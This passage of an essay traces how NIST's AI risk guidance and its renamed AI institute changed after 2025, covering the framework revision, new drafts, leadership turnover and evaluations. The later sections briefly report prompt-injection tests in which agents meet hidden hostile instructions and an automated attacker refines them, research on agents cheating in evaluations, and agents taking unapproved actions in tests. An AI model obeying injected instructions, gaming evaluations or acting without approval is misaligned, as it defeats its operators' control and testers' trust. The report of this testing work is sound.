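The three risks account for 134 of the 430 labels in the profile's tables, nearly a third. At least 40 of the 212 actions have one of these risks as their only label. If NIST applied the instruction to the profile as broadly as possible, it would remove the risks that rank first and third by number of actions.

A narrow reading would remove much less. The framework uses "diversity, equity, inclusion" mainly about the teams that manage AI risk, so NIST could delete the phrase and keep all the advice on testing a system for discrimination. The White House also still wanted work on faked content. In the same plan, it asked NIST to consider turning Guardians of Forensic Evidence, a programme for evaluating deepfakes, into a formal guideline and benchmark for forensic examiners. About half of the profile's actions on Information Integrity concern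 content provenance, and most of those would suit work on faked content. The administration seems to have objected to government involvement in judging what people say, which is narrower than the profile's entry on Information Integrity.

NIST's 2024 profile listed bias, disinformation and environmental damage as ordinary AI risks, alongside leaks of personal data. A year later, the White House wanted the related language removed from the agency's main guidance. This makes it hard to treat the profile as a government's neutral view of AI risk. The Biden administration was content to publish that list, but a different president might never have allowed it.

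### Where the revision stands

NIST had apparently not published a revised framework by early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the instruction. In August, NIST still described the new version as "in progress" on its AI resource centre website. The 2023 text remained online there, including passages on "inequitable or undesirable outcomes" and on risks to the environment and the planet.

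The profile has not visibly changed either. In mid-2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page listed it under its original date, with no note of a revision. The White House named only the framework, so nobody has clearly ordered NIST to edit the profile. But NIST built the profile on the framework's subcategories, so a new framework could make the old profile hard to use.

The text's survival is weak evidence that staff would defend its breadth. NIST may be short of people, waiting for approval, or in no hurry to revise a document that companies already use. In the March briefing, the agency listed the revised framework among resources it would produce to "advance Administration priorities", which suggests that it intended to comply.

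### What NIST's other offices wrote next

New guides are better evidence of the government's priorities than old text, because somebody had to decide to write them. The largest new guide from outside the institute is about computer security. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) came out as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025. It is based on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, an older and separate guide, and divides the subject into protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks made with AI. Two of its nine authors work for NIST. The other seven come from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, so career staff were a smaller share of this team than of the Generative AI Profile's.

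The Cyber AI Profile covers some of the same harms as the 2024 profile under a single heading. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm blog post, mentions fraudulent emails that attackers tailor to one person and make more convincing with deepfakes. In 2024 NIST might have labelled an action against such emails with Information Security, Information Integrity and Human-AI Configuration, since the attack needs a fake and a person who trusts it. In 2025 NIST treated these emails as a cyberattack, with staff training and automated defences as the remedies.

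On 7 April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. This profile does apply the AI framework, keeps the framework's word "trustworthy" in its title, and is meant to help operators choose risk management practices.

Several other projects concern testing. In July NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models on exclusive data in selected areas, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). Exclusive data helps because a model may have seen a public test's questions during training. In August NIST published a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), named after the abbreviation for test, evaluation, verification and validation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that organisations would use the framework's four stages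 to build assessments for their own purposes, because a single standard test suits few of them.

The last of these publications, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge and by the stage of a system's life at which they occur. Apostol Vassilev and Maia Hamin of NIST wrote the draft, dated 9 November, with Alina Oprea of Northeastern University, Alie Fordyce of the voice company ElevenLabs and Xander Davies of the UK institute. It continues an existing NIST series, but NIST (2026) emphasised AI agents when announcing it and added a separate index of attacks on them. An agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instructions is acting against its operator's wishes, so the subject comes close to loss of control, although a person is behind the attack, as with the misuse covered by the 2024 guidance.

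| Date | Work | Main subject | Closest risk in the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Cyber AI Profile, draft | Security of AI systems, and attack and defence with AI | Information Security |
| April 2026 | Critical infrastructure profile, concept note | Risk management for infrastructure operators | No single risk |
| July 2026 | AI Technology Evaluation | Grading models on exclusive data | No single risk |
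| August 2026 | TEVV-Athlon, draft | Assessments that organisations design themselves | No single risk |
| November 2026 | Adversarial Machine Learning, draft | Attacks on AI systems, especially agents | Information Security |

### What the staff kept

NIST's staff seem to have found places in the new orders for some projects they already had or wanted. In the March briefing, NIST matched nearly every project to an instruction in the Action Plan, and some of the matches are loose. It put the Cyber AI Profile under an instruction to help federal agencies run their own evaluations of AI, although the draft is about cybersecurity for organisations in general. It put ARIA, the programme on AI's real-world effects that Reva Schwartz had led, under an instruction to develop the science of measurement, although ARIA began in May 2024, fourteen months before the plan existed.

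The method that lasted was fitting a test to the organisation using it. The TEVV-Athlon draft starts from this principle, which is close to what Schwartz had told the agency before ChatGPT came out. Security research also continued. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the reasoning behind Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring AI systems and updating their defences.

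The range of harms did not last as well. None of the five works in the table is mainly about bias or the environment, which is unsurprising because the White House had shown that it did not want those topics covered. Nor is any of them mainly about harms that the Action Plan did not tell NIST to drop, such as copyright infringement, leaks of private data, emotional attachment to chatbots and confident false output. This is more informative, because NIST's staff could have written about any of these without defying the instruction on the framework. The March briefing touches on two of them, listing privacy and inaccurate results among the problems of protecting AI in a business.

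I think this counts against the prediction about breadth. The profile seems to have been broad mainly because President Biden had ordered a companion to a general framework, and because a public working group and invited specialists contributed to it. After the order was revoked, the staff kept working on measurement and security. But a manager at an agency that has just received such an instruction may avoid anything resembling social policy, including subjects nobody has mentioned, so a shorter list could reflect caution more than the staff's interests.

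### The institute's mandate after June 2025

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute, removing the word "safety" but keeping most of the subject matter. The institute is still instructed to concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, the dangers that dominated its 2024 misuse guidance. The named examples no longer include sexual imagery, which the institute had previously listed with them.

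This is fairly strong evidence that the recruits were not the reason for the focus on weapons and cyberattack. Lutnick was not an ally of the safety community, and he could have given the office a different task. Officials who worried about China, terrorists and hackers wanted the same tests as Paul Christiano's colleagues did.

The institute's mandate also limits it to "demonstrable" risks, which in practice could work much like the profile's rule that a risk needs existing evidence. NIST's measurement staff adopted that rule in 2024, probably out of professional habit. A political appointee's office adopted the similar limit a year later, probably to keep the institute away from speculation about AI taking over. Because similar rules can come from quite different motives, the profile's rule is uncertain evidence of what the staff believed.

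Lutnick's department also added duties that had little to do with severe harm. As NIST lists them, the institute must:

- act as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI
- compare American systems with those of adversaries, and follow the adoption of foreign AI
- look for security weaknesses in adversaries' systems, including backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour
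- oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

At the March 2026 briefing, the institute's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, described five areas of work: adoption in the United States, adoption abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The institute had concentrated on a few dangers in 2024, but it was now also promoting the AI industry.

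The groups around the institute changed their names too. The international network of AI safety institutes that it founded in November 2024 now describes itself as a network for measurement, evaluation and science, as in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The domestic consortium started as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. By March 2026 NIST was calling it the NIST AI Consortium and planned to "re-envision" it, and a Federal Register notice recorded the new name on 29 May. The consortium's membership has hardly changed, from over 280 organisations in 2024 to more than 290 in the March briefing.

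### Directors and staff

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, about two weeks after President Trump took office. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that her departure left the institute's direction unclear. The next appointments suggest that the government had trouble finding a leader it both trusted and considered qualified.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. His best-known research is on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, which places him in the AI safety community. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's account that officials picked someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring process. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* repeats a Washington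 Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic.

On either account, the Trump administration's Commerce Department turned to the safety community for a director about ten months after it removed "safety" from the institute's name. It had no evident wish to adopt that community's priorities. It more likely chose from that community because few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them have worked at the same few companies. If that was also true in 2024, the institute hired safety researchers because it had been told to test for weapons, and their presence explains less about its agenda. On the Post's account, the objection was to Burns's employer, and nobody reported a complaint about his research.

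His replacement, Chris Fall, had a conventional government background. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, held senior posts in naval research and at the White House, and then spent nearly four years at MITRE. His tenure should have been a good test of whether the institute's focus needed safety researchers at the top, but it lasted only three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported his resignation on 20 July. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting head. Two weeks earlier, NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as director of the whole agency.

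The institute has been trying to add staff below the directors. A job notice, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, describes one of its teams as part of a "small, high-powered group" and calls for expertise in evaluation methods. In *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, Smith (2026) reported in March that the institute was inviting AI experts to express interest in working there. It is unclear how many of the first technical recruits remain, which matters for the comparison because the prediction was about what would happen once they had left.

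The institute still has links to the outside safety community. The March briefing lists METR among the organisations that share private tests and data with it, along with RAND, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the data company Scale AI. The institute also has agreements with three frontier developers and with the UK institute. Safety researchers could therefore still influence its methods without working for it.

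### The institute's evaluations

The institute runs four kinds of evaluation, according to the March briefing. It measures general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. It tests for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, chemistry and biology, and for this work it chairs the TRAINS task force with the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. It also assesses Chinese models soon after their release and tests how well AI agents resist attack.

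Four of the sixteen items on NIST's list of the institute's news since the renaming are assessments of Chinese models. Two cover DeepSeek's models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and two cover models from the company Z.ai. In the Action Plan, the White House asked for tests of whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points and censor answers, and the institute published findings under the title "DeepSeek Models Advance CCP Narratives".

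Oddly, these tests cover subjects that the institute had excluded in 2024. Slanted answers are a form of bias, and spreading a government's propaganda is a problem of information integrity. The institute had left bias to the profile, and the White House had told NIST to remove misinformation from the framework. Both subjects came back when the suspected source was a foreign government. This change is hard to attribute to hiring, and it is the clearest case in these years of orders determining what an office studies.

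In its more technical work on agents, the institute built a copy of an office software suite and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic emails and files. It then measured how often an agent working there would obey hostile instructions hidden in the data. Ordinary tests use fixed attacks, so they tend to make models look safer than they are against someone who adapts. The institute later added an automated attacker, which starts with a set of attacks, keeps the most effective, varies them and tries again. The number of attempts it needs to break a model measures the model's security. By this measure, the institute found Chinese models much more vulnerable than leading American ones.

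The institute also published research on how AI agents try to cheat in evaluations to get higher scores, which comes closer to the safety community's main concern. An agent that cheats is pursuing something other than what its testers intended, a small and measurable case of the misaligned goals that NIST had deleted from the draft profile in 2024. The institute may have come to the subject through ordinary measurement science, because a score means little if the agent found a way round the task. NIST complained in a post on measurement that many AI evaluations don't state precisely what they have measured, "much less whether the measurements are valid". A career metrologist and an alignment researcher would both want to study cheating, so the project isn't evidence of which of them proposed it.

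By late 2026 the institute had also issued practices for responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. Such incidents happen inside a developer's facilities, before there is a product for a customer to misuse. The profile's definition of an incident required that harm had occurred, and the misuse guidance assumed a human wrongdoer, so the new practices seem to address something that neither document covered. They came after AI agents had taken unapproved actions in real tests, and that evidence may have led the institute to act when MIRI's comments had not.

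The institute's written guidance has become more like NIST's other work. Its misuse guidance advised companies on when to stop training or withhold a model, while the later documents advise on measurement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on making test results valid and reproducible, and further publications covered the statistics of evaluations and how to monitor systems after release. A draft on evaluating uplift, open for comment until 22 February 2027, covers the same kind of comparison that NIST had used for its reassuring finding about language models and biological attacks.

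The focus on weapons and cyberattack outlasted the first leaders, while the advice on thresholds and halting development, which owed most to the safety community's methods, went no further. This somewhat supports the view that the recruits influenced how the institute approached its subjects more than which subjects it chose. But the pattern would look the same if the new administration had simply disliked advice that might slow American companies.

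### Staff who left NIST

Testing either prediction required NIST's staff or its orders to change while the other stayed the same. To test whether breadth came from the staff, the staff had to stay while the orders changed. But Elham Tabassi and Schwartz, who had led much of the agency's work on AI risk and on bias, both left. If NIST wrote less about social harms afterwards, that may be partly because the people who would have written about them had left.

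At the institute too, the effect of new staff is hard to separate from the effect of new orders, because both changed. The renaming, the new mandate and the Action Plan all came within six months of Kelly's departure. The fact that the institute's work on weapons continued is still informative, because either change might have ended it. Its new interest in China and in adoption is less informative, because either new orders or new managers could explain it.

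The two offices have also become harder to compare, because one can no longer serve as a control for the other when they write guidance together. In May 2026, M. S. Raunak of the Information Technology Laboratory and Peter Cihon of the institute jointly presented *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), on preparing the government for AI failures. The White House had asked NIST as a whole, including the institute, to do that work.

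Some of the decisions have moved out of NIST. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, and CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished. A month later, Reuters reported that officials from the institute were to move to the White House. NIST's public documents were a reasonable guide to the government's priorities on AI risk in 2024, but since the summer of 2026 some of the most important choices have been in unpublished papers.
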